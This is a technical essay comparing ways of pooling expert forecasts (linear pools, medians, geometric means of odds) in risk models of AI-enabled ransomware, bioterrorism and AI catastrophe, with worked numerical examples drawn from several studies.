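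SaferAI then fitted a curve to each set from the second round. If an expert is 80% confident in a range, the curve must put 20% of its probability outside that range. SaferAI treats the best guess as the mode, the single most likely value. It uses beta distributions for probabilities and PERT distributions for numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars. A PERT distribution is a beta curve stretched over a range from $a$ to $b$, with mode $m$ and mean $(a+4m+b)/6$. If the fitted range runs from 1 to 100 groups and the best guess is 10, the mean is 23.5. Averaging the experts' best guesses directly would miss this difference between mode and mean, and SaferAI rejects that method as statistically unsound.

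SaferAI's use of the PERT curve shortens the tail before any pooling, because the curve has a hard upper limit. When the best guess lies near the bottom of the range, that limit is about 2.2 times the 95th percentile. A lognormal curve with an error factor of 10, like those in the constructed panel, has a 1.3% chance of exceeding about 2.2 times its own 95th percentile, and values above that point account for about a fifth of its mean.

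SaferAI combines the nine experts' estimates by running a simulation many times. In each run, it picks one expert at random, with equal probability, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values together. The results form an equally weighted linear pool of the experts' distributions for total annual damage.

### Pooling before or after the calculation

An analyst could instead pool each factor across the experts and draw the factors separately. A run might then combine one expert's number of attackers with another's chance of success, even if neither expert would accept the combination.

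This is why the constructed panel gave two figures for the mean risk removed, 0.44% and 0.17%. Its four baseline risks and four levels of effectiveness make 16 combinations, but the experts believe only four of them. Drawing the two quantities separately makes all 16 equally likely. One combination that no expert believes, D's high baseline risk with A's 90% effectiveness, accounts for a third of the resulting mean.

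| Mean annual figure for the constructed panel | Pool each quantity, then multiply | Multiply for each expert, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 0.74% | 0.74% |
| Risk removed | 0.44% | 0.17% |
| Residual risk | 0.30% | 0.57% |
| Share of baseline risk removed | 60% | 23% |

Pooling first makes the safeguard look more than two and a half times as valuable and roughly halves the residual risk. If $b$ is baseline risk and $e$ is effectiveness, and bars stand for means under the linear pool, then

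$$\overline{be}=\bar b\,\bar e+\operatorname{cov}(b,e)$$

The covariance is −0.27 percentage points here, and multiplying the separate means leaves it out.

In a ransomware model the error could easily go the other way. An expert who thinks AI greatly helps criminals may give high values for every factor. Suppose one expert expects AI to leave the number of groups, the attempts per group, the chance of success and the damage unchanged, while another expects each of them to triple. Their totals are 1 and 81 times the risk without AI, which average 41. Averaging each factor first doubles all four, which gives only 16 times the risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* cites this correlation between an expert's estimates as the reason for taking all the factors in a run from one person.

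The method keeps each expert's answers together, but it can lose what the expert believes about how the factors are related, because the simulation draws an expert's factors independently within a run. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more criminals might try an attack if it succeeded more often, and that the model leaves this out. Suppose an expert thinks it equally likely that AI will help a lot, giving 1,000 attempts with a 20% success rate, or only a little, giving 100 attempts with a 2% success rate. The expert expects 101 successful attacks on average. Independent draws give an average of 60.5, because they also pair 1,000 attempts with the 2% rate and 100 attempts with the 20% rate.

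An expert might not endorse the total that the model calculates from their answers. For example, they might accept every estimate but think that defenders would respond to heavy losses in a way the formula ignores. Asking each expert for a total as well would reveal such differences. If the experts agreed on the factors but gave very different totals, the narrow range of calculated totals would reflect SaferAI's formula more than agreement about the risk.

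SaferAI proposes to add safeguards later as one more factor, the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access to the AI system's capabilities. To preserve the link between each expert's views of the threat and of the safeguard, an analyst would have to ask the same experts for this probability and, in each run, draw it from the same expert as the other factors. A separate panel of safeguard specialists might know more about jailbreaks, but the analyst would then have to guess how their answers relate to the first panel's.

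### How far the nine experts disagreed

The experts' estimates varied much more for quantities than for probabilities. For quantities, the variation also grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Part of the reason may be that a probability can't exceed one, while a number of attackers or a sum of money has no such limit. SaferAI also suggests that the experts were unsure what success on hard benchmark tasks would mean for real attacks.

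The mean total risk lay above the interquartile range of the pooled distribution, so more than three quarters of the simulated values were lower than the mean. For a single lognormal curve, this happens only when the 95th percentile is more than about nine times the median. Disagreement between experts can also produce it. If eight experts each expected damage of $1 million and a ninth expected $20 million, the pooled mean would be $3.1 million, and the ninth expert would account for 71% of it. Long tails in several experts' distributions could give a similar result, and readers cannot tell from the pooled curve alone which explanation is right. In either case, a reader who saw only the interquartile range would underestimate the expected loss, and therefore the value of a safeguard.

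SaferAI also checked whether experts expressed more uncertainty when they were far from the group. For each expert, it measured the rank correlation between the width of a range and the distance of the best guess from the group's mean. The correlations averaged 0.38 and ran from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts gave ranges that were hardly any wider when they disagreed with the group. These experts weren't necessarily wrong, since the whole group could be far from the truth, but the result counts in favour of the linear pool, which gives narrow ranges no extra weight. In a logarithmic pool of bell curves, the centre moves towards the experts with the narrowest curves, whether or not their confidence is justified.

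Equal weights also have a drawback, because questionable answers count as much as the others. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure supplied for attackers without AI, and SaferAI suspects that the expert had ignored that figure. Another gave the same estimate at every level of capability. The simulation still uses each expert's answers in one run out of nine.

The pooled tail is long but probably still too short, because the estimates leave out the variation between attacks, as Murray and colleagues warn. An expert who thinks mainly of typical incidents may also leave extreme ones out of the estimate of average damage, and pooling cannot correct this if all nine experts do the same.

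The percentiles also describe uncertainty about expected annual damage, not the damage in a particular year. If every expert were sure that an attack costing $100 billion had a 1% chance of happening each year, the pooled distribution would be a single spike at $1 billion. It would not show that 99 years out of 100 bring no damage and one brings $100 billion. To apply a limit on the chance of a very bad year, the analyst therefore also has to simulate the attacks.

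### Experts simulated with a language model

SaferAI simulated the panels for its other eight cyber models by prompting the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security specialists. It also tried this method on the ransomware model to compare the simulated estimates with the human ones. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%.

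The model multiplies its factors, so such shortfalls compound. If the number of groups, the attempts and the damage were each 70% below the human panel's estimates, their product would be less than 3% of the human figure. In some of SaferAI's results, the increase in total risk was more than ten times as large with the human panel's estimates as with the simulated panel's.

The simulated experts also differed less from one another. The tail of the human experts' total risk distribution became heavier as the AI system became more capable, whereas the simulated experts' distribution showed no clear pattern. A linear pool can preserve only the disagreement already in the panel, so pooling five versions of one language model may give a narrow distribution even when the evidence is poor.

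Narrow ranges can lower the mean even if the best guess stays the same. In the example with a best guess of 10 groups, lowering the top of the range from 100 to 30 cuts the mean from 23.5 to 11.8. SaferAI saw this effect in two models, one of state espionage and one of ransomware attacks on large firms. In both, current AI appeared to reduce the risk. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but they had also given narrower and more symmetric ranges than the skewed ones supplied for attacks without AI, which reduced the means further.

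The wording of the questions may explain some of the gap between human and simulated panels. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) repeated the ransomware elicitation with panels simulated by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Both panels estimated that the ransom would be lower than it is without AI. The briefing had listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel had multiplied these figures and started from $165,000, although the question was only about the size of the payment. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every capability level. Opus 4.1's estimates began close to the human figures but rose to 1.7 times the median at the highest level.

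Using $165,000 in place of $550,000 makes an estimate 70% too low, which matches the largest shortfall that SaferAI reported. Lorenz and Fritz used different language models from SaferAI, so their experiment cannot show that SaferAI's simulated experts made the same mistake. It does show that panel members can appear to disagree because they are answering different questions, in which case a linear pool would mix estimates of two different quantities. The simulated and human panels also diverged on the numbers of attackers and attempts, which the rewording did not address.

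Lorenz and Fritz also measured how much variety the simulated experts added. In the first round, different experts played by the same language model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart, while the same expert played by different models gave answers 4.8 points apart. After the experts saw a summary of the group's views, the gaps were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Most of the variation thus came from the choice of language model. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by first-round answers and by disagreement between models, not by the final spread within a panel. This favours building a simulated linear pool from several language models over adding more experts played by one model.

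### Pooling estimates of a security control

Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, ask experts what share of exploitation a security control prevents, which is closer to a safeguard's effectiveness. They start from a public forecasting system that gives each known software vulnerability a probability $q$ of being exploited within 30 days. A control with effectiveness $e$ reduces this probability to $q(1-e)$.

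Each expert gives a median and a 90th percentile for $e$, and Shaffer and Voicu fit a beta distribution to these two values. The experts also grade their own expertise on an ordered scale. Shaffer and Voicu build one linear pool with equal weights and another that uses the grades as multipliers. They illustrate the method with a sample survey of eight experts, not results from a real panel.

They acknowledge that arithmetic on such grades is invalid and call it a practical compromise. The grades have an order, but a grade of 4 isn't necessarily worth twice a grade of 2. Suppose an expert with a grade of 5 puts effectiveness at 90% and another with a grade of 2 puts it at 40%. The mean is 65% with equal weights and 76% when weighted by grade. If the lowest grade were 0 instead of 1, the same experts would have grades of 4 and 1, and the weighted mean would be 80%.

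Nobody has checked whether people who rate themselves highly give better estimates. This is a larger problem than the scale, and a better scale would not solve it. People who are more confident in their own expertise get more weight, and seed questions would at least test that confidence against known answers.

Shaffer and Voicu take the mean and median of each pool and use the lowest of the four values as the control's effectiveness until they have observations of its performance. The equally weighted mean and median are always among the four, so the self-rated expertise weights can lower the chosen value but never raise it. The extra weight given to a self-declared authority can therefore change the result only if that person distrusts the control.

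The linear pool preserves the experts' disagreement, as Shaffer and Voicu point out, but the next step discards it by reducing the pooled distribution to a single value. Eight experts who all say 60% could produce the same value as eight whose estimates range from 20% to 95%. Shaffer and Voicu accept this loss to keep the calculation simple and propose drawing values from the full distribution in future versions.

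### Whether the lowest central value is cautious

A low value of $e$ raises the estimated residual risk, so it is cautious when checking whether that risk is below a limit. But the rule chooses the lowest of four central values, which is still a central value. For the constructed panel with equal weights, the mean effectiveness is 60% and the median, taken as the midpoint between the middle two experts, is 65%. The rule would choose 60%, although two of the four experts think the safeguard does worse than that. To be 95% confident about the residual risk, an analyst needs the lower tail of the effectiveness distribution as well as the upper tail of the baseline risk.

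In that panel, an effectiveness of 60% is too high even for estimating the mean risk, because the experts' own residual risks average 0.57%, which corresponds to an effectiveness of 23%. Shaffer and Voicu largely avoid this problem because their exploit probabilities come from a forecasting system, not from the experts who judge the control. An AI developer whose panel estimated both the threat and the safeguard would not have that protection.

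The same problem arises when several controls protect the same system. Shaffer and Voicu assume the controls work independently and multiply the shares of attacks that get past each one. Suppose one expert thinks each of two controls stops 90% of attacks and another thinks each stops 10%. The mean effectiveness of each control is 50%, which implies that 25% of attacks get past both. The experts' separate estimates imply 1% and 81%, which average 41%. To reproduce that average, the analyst would have to set each control's effectiveness at 36%.

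When an attacker can try repeatedly, another simplification may outweigh the caution. The formula $q(1-e)$ assumes the control has a single chance to block everything that might happen in 30 days. If the control instead acted separately on each of many independent attempts, the residual probability would be $1-(1-q)^{1-e}$. With $q$ at 90% and $e$ at 60%, the first formula gives 36% and the second 60%. Even lowering $e$ to 40% in the first formula gives only 54%. The two formulas nearly agree when exploitation is unlikely, so the difference matters most for heavily attacked systems.

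Using the low value has the opposite effect on a decision about buying a control. Suppose the expected loss without the control is $100 million a year, the control's mean effectiveness is 60%, and the lowest central value is 50%. If the control costs $55 million a year, it would avert an expected $60 million in losses, but under the rule the estimate is only $50 million, so the buyer turns it down. The rule is cautious about spending on an unproven control, but it leaves people exposed to a risk that was worth reducing.

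The choice can also change the order in which an organisation acts. Two equally exposed groups of computers might each have a 10% chance of exploitation before any control. The first group already has the control, and the organisation can either patch that group or install the control on the second. If the control is 60% effective, patching removes the remaining 4 percentage points of risk from the first group, while installing the control removes 6 from the second. At 40% effectiveness the figures are reversed, so a low estimate favours patching the first group.

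Shaffer and Voicu tested whether using a single effectiveness value changed their rankings. They drew effectiveness values for five controls 1,000 times and found that the top five actions stayed the same, with a rank correlation of 0.94 across the whole list. This held when the estimates for each control were at least as informative as about 20 observations. The test covers uncertainty around an estimate, not the effect of deliberately choosing a low one. A stable ranking also doesn't show that the estimated risk reduction is large enough to justify the cost.

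Later evidence can outweigh the experts' initial caution. Shaffer and Voicu explain that security logs count only the attacks a control detects, so a control that stops 70% of attacks can look almost perfect. They rely on the experts' lower estimate to offset this. But suppose that estimate is 60% and carries the weight of 20 observations. After 1,000 logged attacks, all blocked, their updating rule raises the estimated effectiveness to 99%. The logs of an AI misuse classifier would have the same gap if nobody noticed the harmful requests that got through. Shaffer and Voicu recommend simulated attacks and penetration tests, because the testers know how many attempts they made and can count the ones the control missed.

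## Group medians in two studies of AI and biological risk

A few high estimates could greatly raise the mean damage in SaferAI's ransomware model, but they would hardly change a median. Two 2025 studies of AI and biological risk report their panels' views as medians. The Forecasting Research Institute took the median of its experts' forecasts of an epidemic. A report from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, gives separate medians of its reviewers' 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

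### The middle of 46 forecasts

The median of a set of forecasts is the middle probability when they are ranked, or the midpoint of the middle two if the number of experts is even. The institute's July 2025 study had 46 experts, so a median of all their answers depends directly on only the 23rd and 24th. The study's medians for the annual epidemic risk were 0.3% overall, 1.25% in one AI scenario and 0.4% in that scenario with safeguards.

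The experts considered thirteen AI capability scenarios. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test, and the median risk estimate was 1.5%. The 22 generalist forecasters gave similar answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the safeguards in the 0.4% scenario included a requirement that developers keep frontier models proprietary instead of publishing their weights. The package also included screening of DNA orders. It therefore covers much more than a developer's own defences, and the whole fall of 0.85 percentage points can't be attributed to those defences.

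In the institute's chart of the capability scenarios, the black line through each median is a 95% confidence interval for that median. It shows how precisely the survey estimates the median, not how much the experts disagree. With 46 answers, such an interval typically runs from about the 17th-ranked answer to the 30th, so the sixteen most worried experts could all multiply their forecasts by ten without moving either end.

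Forecasts can vary widely around such a median. Parry, Williams and colleagues put a near-identical question to a later panel in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median was again 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%.

The minority is sometimes right. Most participants in the July 2025 study expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The median date was years too late. A linear pool would have kept some probability on an early date if any participant had thought one possible.

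### What a minority can change without moving the median

The institute's medians could have been the same even if the experts with the highest and lowest estimates had given very different answers. In every row of the invented example below, 36 of 46 experts put the annual risk at 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. The other ten experts' answers change from row to row, but the medians stay at 1.25% and 0.4%.

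| Risk according to the other ten experts | Mean baseline risk | Mean residual risk | Mean risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25% without safeguards, 0.4% with them | 1.25% | 0.40% | 0.85% |
| 1.25% with or without safeguards | 1.25% | 0.58% | 0.67% |
| 20% without safeguards, 18% with them | 5.33% | 4.23% | 1.10% |
| 20% without safeguards, 2% with them | 5.33% | 0.75% | 4.58% |

In the third row, the ten worried experts account for 82% of the mean baseline risk and 93% of the mean residual risk. They also doubt the safeguards, so the package removes only 21% of the mean baseline risk, compared with the 68% suggested by the medians. In the last row, the same ten experts trust the safeguards, and the package removes more than five times as much risk as the medians suggest. A reader who sees only the medians cannot tell which situation is real.

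The median and mean can differ this much in real surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. At least half of the researchers answered 5% or less, so the rest must have averaged at least 27% to bring the mean up to 16.2%.

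Subtracting one group median from another can also misstate the median reduction in risk that experts expect. Suppose three experts expect a safeguard to reduce the annual risk from 0.5% to 0.4%, from 1.25% to 1.2%, and from 5% to 0.3%. The median risk is 1.25% without the safeguard and 0.4% with it, a difference of 0.85 percentage points. But the experts' individual reductions are 0.1, 0.05 and 4.7 percentage points, with a median of 0.1. An analyst who wants the median reduction therefore has to calculate each expert's reduction before taking the median.

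### Eleven reviewers of one risk model

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated the chance that one person or a very small group would deliberately start an epidemic. The model multiplies six factors, from the number of people with the means to attempt an attack to the number of deaths in an epidemic. Many of the values were Righetti's own judgements, so eleven reviewers supplied theirs as well. Six were subject-matter experts, chosen partly because their published views differed. The other five were superforecasters, generalists with excellent forecasting records.

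Each reviewer gave a 5th and a 95th percentile for every factor, and an online tool fitted a lognormal curve by default. The tool showed the overall risk these answers implied. The reviewer then gave a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for that risk directly and could depart from the calculated result. Several did, though Righetti judged the model a good approximation overall.

Asking reviewers for the total separately gives them a chance to correct for a bias that Righetti calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Anyone who gets past the early steps of a plan is probably more capable than average and so has a better chance at the later ones. If reviewers forget this when they estimate each step, multiplying their estimates will give a total that is too low.

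Righetti then took the group's median at each percentile. The table shows the resulting 50th percentiles, with the 5th and 95th in brackets. The estimates in the last column are conditional on AI systems crossing two thresholds for helping attackers, with no new safeguards.

| Annual estimate | Without the AI capabilities | With the AI capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Epidemic risk, all eleven reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
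| Epidemic risk, six experts only | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Epidemic risk, Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths, all eleven reviewers | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| Expected deaths, six experts only | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |
| Expected deaths, Righetti | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

A safeguard that cancelled all of the AI's help would bring the group's estimate from 0.6% back down to 0.1%, a drop of 0.5 percentage points. For the six experts alone, the drop would be 0.4 points, because their estimate without AI is 0.2%, twice the whole group's.

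These figures are fairly close to those of the institute's study, but the two studies are not independent. Righetti co-authored the institute's study, and the institute recommended the five superforecasters for their high-quality responses to it. The reviewers had also read a draft of Righetti's reasoning, which may have moved their answers towards it. Righetti accepts this risk in order to give reviewers more information than the institute's participants had. The questions also differed, since the institute's included laboratory accidents.

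### Reading the group's figures

Medians of related quantities may be inconsistent with each other. The six experts' median estimate of epidemic risk triples with AI, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median estimate of expected deaths rises only from 5,000 to 7,000. Dividing deaths by risk gives 2.5 million deaths per epidemic without the AI capabilities and about 1.2 million with them. Some experts may have expected less harm per epidemic with AI, because several thought that AI would add more of the less skilled attackers, who would cause less damage. But the two medians may also have come from different experts, in which case the ratio would not represent any one expert's view.

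Each reviewer was unsure of the expected number of deaths per year, and the 8,000 in the table is a median of that uncertainty. A lognormal curve through the group's 50th and 95th percentiles has a mean of about 71,000 deaths a year with the AI capabilities and about 20,000 without them. On this calculation, AI adds roughly 50,000 expected deaths a year, whereas subtracting the medians gives 6,000.

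Righetti values a death at about $8.75 million and puts the AI contribution in the model at about $100 billion a year. At the same value per death, the reviewers' medians give about $53 billion a year and the fitted means about $450 billion. If new safeguards became necessary at $100 billion, the same reviewers' answers would therefore justify them when summarized by the fitted means but not by the medians.

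There is a similar gap between Righetti and the reviewers, despite their apparent agreement. With the AI capabilities, their medians for epidemic risk are 1.05% and 0.6%, which is close for a question this uncertain, but Righetti's 95th percentile is almost four times the reviewers'. Lognormal curves fitted to each median and 95th percentile have means of about 3.3% and 1.0%, so Righetti's expected risk is more than three times the group's.

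### Ranges that do not overlap

For several factors in the model, some reviewers' 90% ranges did not overlap, meaning one reviewer's 95th percentile was lower than another's 5th. Righetti interprets this as real disagreement of a kind already familiar in biosecurity debates. Charts in the report show the individual ranges, but the group's three percentiles do not show the disagreement.

Suppose three reviewers give central estimates of 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and each is 90% confident of being right to within a factor of three. The middle reviewer has the median 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so the group's range is the same as that reviewer's, about 0.03% to 0.3%, and does not overlap either of the other two ranges. If reviewers differ in how confident they are, the three median percentiles can come from three different people, and the group's range may be one that nobody gave.

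Righetti observes that the uncertainty within the expert group, within the superforecaster group and in the report's own estimates is much larger than the differences between the three. This makes the choice between experts and superforecasters less of a concern. But it is little guide to how much individuals differ, because taking the median within each group has already removed most of that variation.

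The group's ranges also widen as the questions get further from the evidence. They span a factor of about ten for the number of people capable of an attack, a hundred for the epidemic risk and a thousand for expected deaths. The median is therefore least informative about expected deaths, which matter most to a safeguard's value because they are what it is supposed to reduce.

### The median of percentiles on the constructed panel

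For the four constructed experts, the method takes the midpoint of the middle two values at each percentile. Those values come from B and C at every percentile, so the method is equivalent here to quantile averaging without A and D. B and C's medians for risk removed are 0.008% and 0.05%, so the group's median is 0.029%. The resulting curve has an error factor of 10, as B and C do, and its mean is 2.66 times its median, or 0.077%.

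| Annual figure | Median of percentiles | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed: median | 0.029% | 0.019% |
| Risk removed: mean | 0.077% | 0.172% |
| Risk removed: 95th percentile | 0.29% | 0.75% |
| Residual risk: median | 0.026% | 0.010% |
| Residual risk: mean | 0.069% | 0.57% |
| Residual risk: 95th percentile | 0.26% | 2.6% |
| Chance that residual risk exceeds 1% | 0.5% | 11% |

The mean risk removed is less than half of what the linear pool gives, and the mean residual risk is about an eighth of what it gives. The safeguard therefore looks less valuable but more effective, removing 53% of the mean baseline risk instead of 23%. Both changes come mainly from dropping D, who sees the most risk and trusts the safeguard least. A regulator who wanted 95% confidence that the residual risk was below 1% would approve the safeguard on these figures, although one of the four experts gives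 a 44% chance that the residual risk is above 1%.

Now suppose D raises their median baseline risk tenfold, to 10% a year. The median of percentiles doesn't change, because D was already above the middle two. The mean risk removed under the linear pool rises from 0.17% to about 1.1%, even after capping risks above 100% at 100%.

The method is more sensitive to the experts near the middle. If C's baseline risk were ten times higher, C and D would change places, and the mean of the middle two estimates of risk removed would rise from 0.077% to 0.28%. D, who gives the highest estimate, can also change the result by moving below the middle. If D decided that the safeguard did nothing, D's estimate would become the lowest, A and B would become the middle two, and the mean would fall to 0.012%.

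On a panel this small, the choice of members matters as much as their answers. Without A, the mean risk removed would be C's 0.13%, and without D it would be B's 0.021%. Large panels are less sensitive to who is chosen if many answers lie close to the middle. But if a panel of any size is split into two distant camps, adding one or two members can decide which camp contains the median.

### Protection from errors and exaggeration

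One reason to use medians is that people easily make mistakes with very small probabilities. If one of eleven reviewers types 3% instead of 0.03%, the group's mean forecast rises by 0.27 percentage points, nearly three times the reviewers' estimate of the risk without AI. The median moves no further than the next answer in rank, and often doesn't move at all. Righetti did find clear errors or inconsistencies in some responses, and invited those reviewers to correct them. One reviewer reported losing track of what they thought as they worked through the model.

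Medians also limit what an expert can gain by exaggerating. When a panel reports the mean, an expert who wants stricter safeguards can keep raising the group's estimate by giving a higher probability than they believe, up to 100%. The median doesn't change when an expert who is already above it gives a higher figure. A single expert with a strong interest in the outcome, such as a developer's employee or a committed campaigner, therefore has little influence, though enough experts exaggerating in the same direction can still move the median.

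With an odd number of experts, the median has another advantage over quantile averaging: it does not depend on the scale. The sixth of eleven reviewers ranked by risk is also the sixth ranked by the logarithm of risk. With an even number, the choice of midpoint still depends on the scale. For the constructed panel, the geometric midpoint between B and C would give a mean risk removed of 0.053% instead of 0.077%.

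These are good reasons to use a median to describe typical opinion, or to stop one bad answer from distorting the results of a survey that nobody has time to check. They are weaker here because Righetti gave reviewers the chance to correct clear errors, so many of the remaining high estimates were probably sincere. The median ignores how high those estimates are, which discards part of what the reviewers believe.

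### When the extremes carry the expected loss

If an analyst thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, doubling the highest estimate raises the expected risk removed. A median does not reflect this increase, because it ignores how far the highest estimate is from the middle.

In the instructions to reviewers, Righetti makes the same point about uncertainty within a single forecast, warning that most of the expected damage may come from the tail. In one example, a 10% chance of ten million deaths contributes a million of about 1.4 million expected deaths. A curve fitted only to the likelier outcomes misses that tail and gives about 0.4 million. Reviewers were therefore supposed to estimate their own tails with great care. Taking medians across the group then ignores how far the most worried reviewers' estimates lie above the middle, even though very high estimates from a tenth of the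 panel can dominate its average in the same way that a 10% chance can dominate one person's expected total.

A median reduces the influence of very high estimates, which may be justified if the experts are not equally likely to be right and such estimates are often wrong. However, the size of this reduction is not explicit. For the constructed panel, a linear pool would match the 0.077% mean risk removed if D had a weight of about 5% and the other three experts shared the rest equally. To match the mean residual risk of 0.069%, D's weight would have to be about 1%. Taking the median of percentiles is thus equivalent to giving D four or five times as much weight for the risk removed as for the residual risk, and both weights would be lower if D's estimates were higher. An analyst who has reasons to doubt D can instead choose one weight, apply it to both quantities and defend it openly.

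## Arithmetic and geometric averages of AI catastrophe forecasts

A geometric mean, unlike a median, depends on how far the outer forecasts lie from the middle. It measures that distance in ratios, so one very low forecast can cancel a high one. In 2022, Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* used a geometric mean to put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the same results is 9.7%, and several readers replied that this was the right figure.

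### Averaging odds instead of probabilities

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. If expert $i$ gives probability $p_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the logarithmic pool gives "yes" a score of $\prod_i p_i^{w_i}$ and "no" a score of $\prod_i(1-p_i)^{w_i}$. It then divides both scores by their sum to turn them into probabilities. That sum cancels in the pooled odds:

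$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\prod_i\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{w_i}$$

With equal weights, this is the geometric mean of the experts' odds. Taking logarithms turns it into an ordinary average of their log odds.

Suppose one expert puts the annual risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.01% and another puts it at 10%. Their odds are 1 to 9,999 and 1 to 9. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1 to 300, a probability of about 0.33%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is about 5%. If the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the expected annual loss is about $330 million using the geometric mean and $5 billion using the arithmetic mean.

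### Forty-two forecasts from 2022

Bates wrote the essay for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. The fund's central estimate was a 15% chance of catastrophe if someone invented artificial general intelligence (AGI), and it had given 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. Their answers reflect opinion in 2022 and are not a current estimate.

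The survey split the catastrophe into six steps adapted from a 2021 report by Joseph Carlsmith. The forecasts for each step assume that the earlier steps have happened. The averages below are geometric means of odds.

| Step | All respondents | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
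| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| AGI goes on to disempower roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% | 29.6% |

Bates thought that multiplying averages hid the effect of disagreement, and borrowed another method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord. For each of the six steps, a computer picks one respondent's answer at random, and then it multiplies the six answers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. One low answer makes the whole product low because none of the other answers can exceed 100%.

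Bates concluded from this that "we probably live in a low-risk world". The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds across the 5,000 results. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, another grantmaker, named Bates among the winners of its own contest on AI risk.

The result depends on the order of work as well as on the average:

| Order of work | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
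| Average each step, then multiply | 9.7% | 18.7% |
| Multiply randomly drawn answers, then average | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then average | 17.3% | 2.3% |

A simpler example shows why the geometric mean falls from 18.7% to 1.6%. Suppose that for each of two steps, half the respondents answer 1% and half answer 99%. The geometric mean of odds is 50% for each step, and the product is 25%. If we instead draw one answer at random for each step and multiply them, the four equally likely products are 0.01%, 0.99%, 0.99% and 98%, and their geometric mean by odds is 2.6%. The arithmetic mean is 25% whether we average before or after multiplying.

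The respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and the geometric mean of those answers was 23.2%. Bates took this as a sign that the survey was consistent, because it is close to 18.7%. But 23.2% is about ten times the 2.3% that comes from multiplying each person's own answers. Some people skipped questions, which may explain part of the gap. Others may have committed the multiple-stage fallacy that Righetti warned reviewers about, or been thinking of routes to catastrophe outside the six steps.

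### What the low-risk worlds imply

The claim about low-risk worlds treats each simulated result as a possible value of the true risk. The chance of catastrophe would then be the arithmetic mean of the results, which is 9.7%. The 5% of results at 50% or higher would alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points, more than the headline figure of 1.6%. Anyone who accepts the claim therefore has to reject the headline figure.

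Bates's better argument for looking at the whole distribution was that funders should pay to find out whether the risk is high or low. Suppose the annual risk of a $100 billion catastrophe is equally likely to be 0.01% or 10%, and a safeguard that halves the risk costs $3 billion a year. The safeguard would avert about $2.5 billion in expected losses a year, which is less than it costs. If the risk were known to be 10%, it would avert $5 billion. Research that revealed the true risk would let funders buy the safeguard only if the risk were 10%, for an expected gain of $1 billion a year.

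### The case for averaging odds

Neyman and Roughgarden interpret logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so evidence adds up in log odds. Moving a forecast from 10% down to 0.01% takes very strong evidence, as strong as moving it from 10% up to 99.2%. The arithmetic mean hardly reflects the strength of such evidence, since averaging 10% with either 0.1% or 0.01% gives about 5%.

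The geometric mean of odds has also done well on questions with known answers. In 2014, Satopää and colleagues pooled forecasts from 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean had a better Brier score (the average squared difference between forecast and outcome) than the arithmetic mean or the median.

An extremised version did better still. Extremising raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the forecast further from 50%. It is meant for experts who have separate evidence, which neither average adds together. If two experts both start at 50% and separate evidence moves each to 80%, squaring the pooled odds gives 94%, which is the right answer for someone with both pieces of evidence.

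When the experts' evidence overlaps, the right power is lower. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) suggests a power that depends on the number of experts and approaches 1.73 for large panels, assuming each extra forecast adds less information than the last.

A larger test uses 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from the public forecasting site Metaculus. The scores below give more weight to recent forecasts, and lower scores are better.

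| Pooling rule | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Arithmetic mean, extremised | 0.112 | 0.355 |
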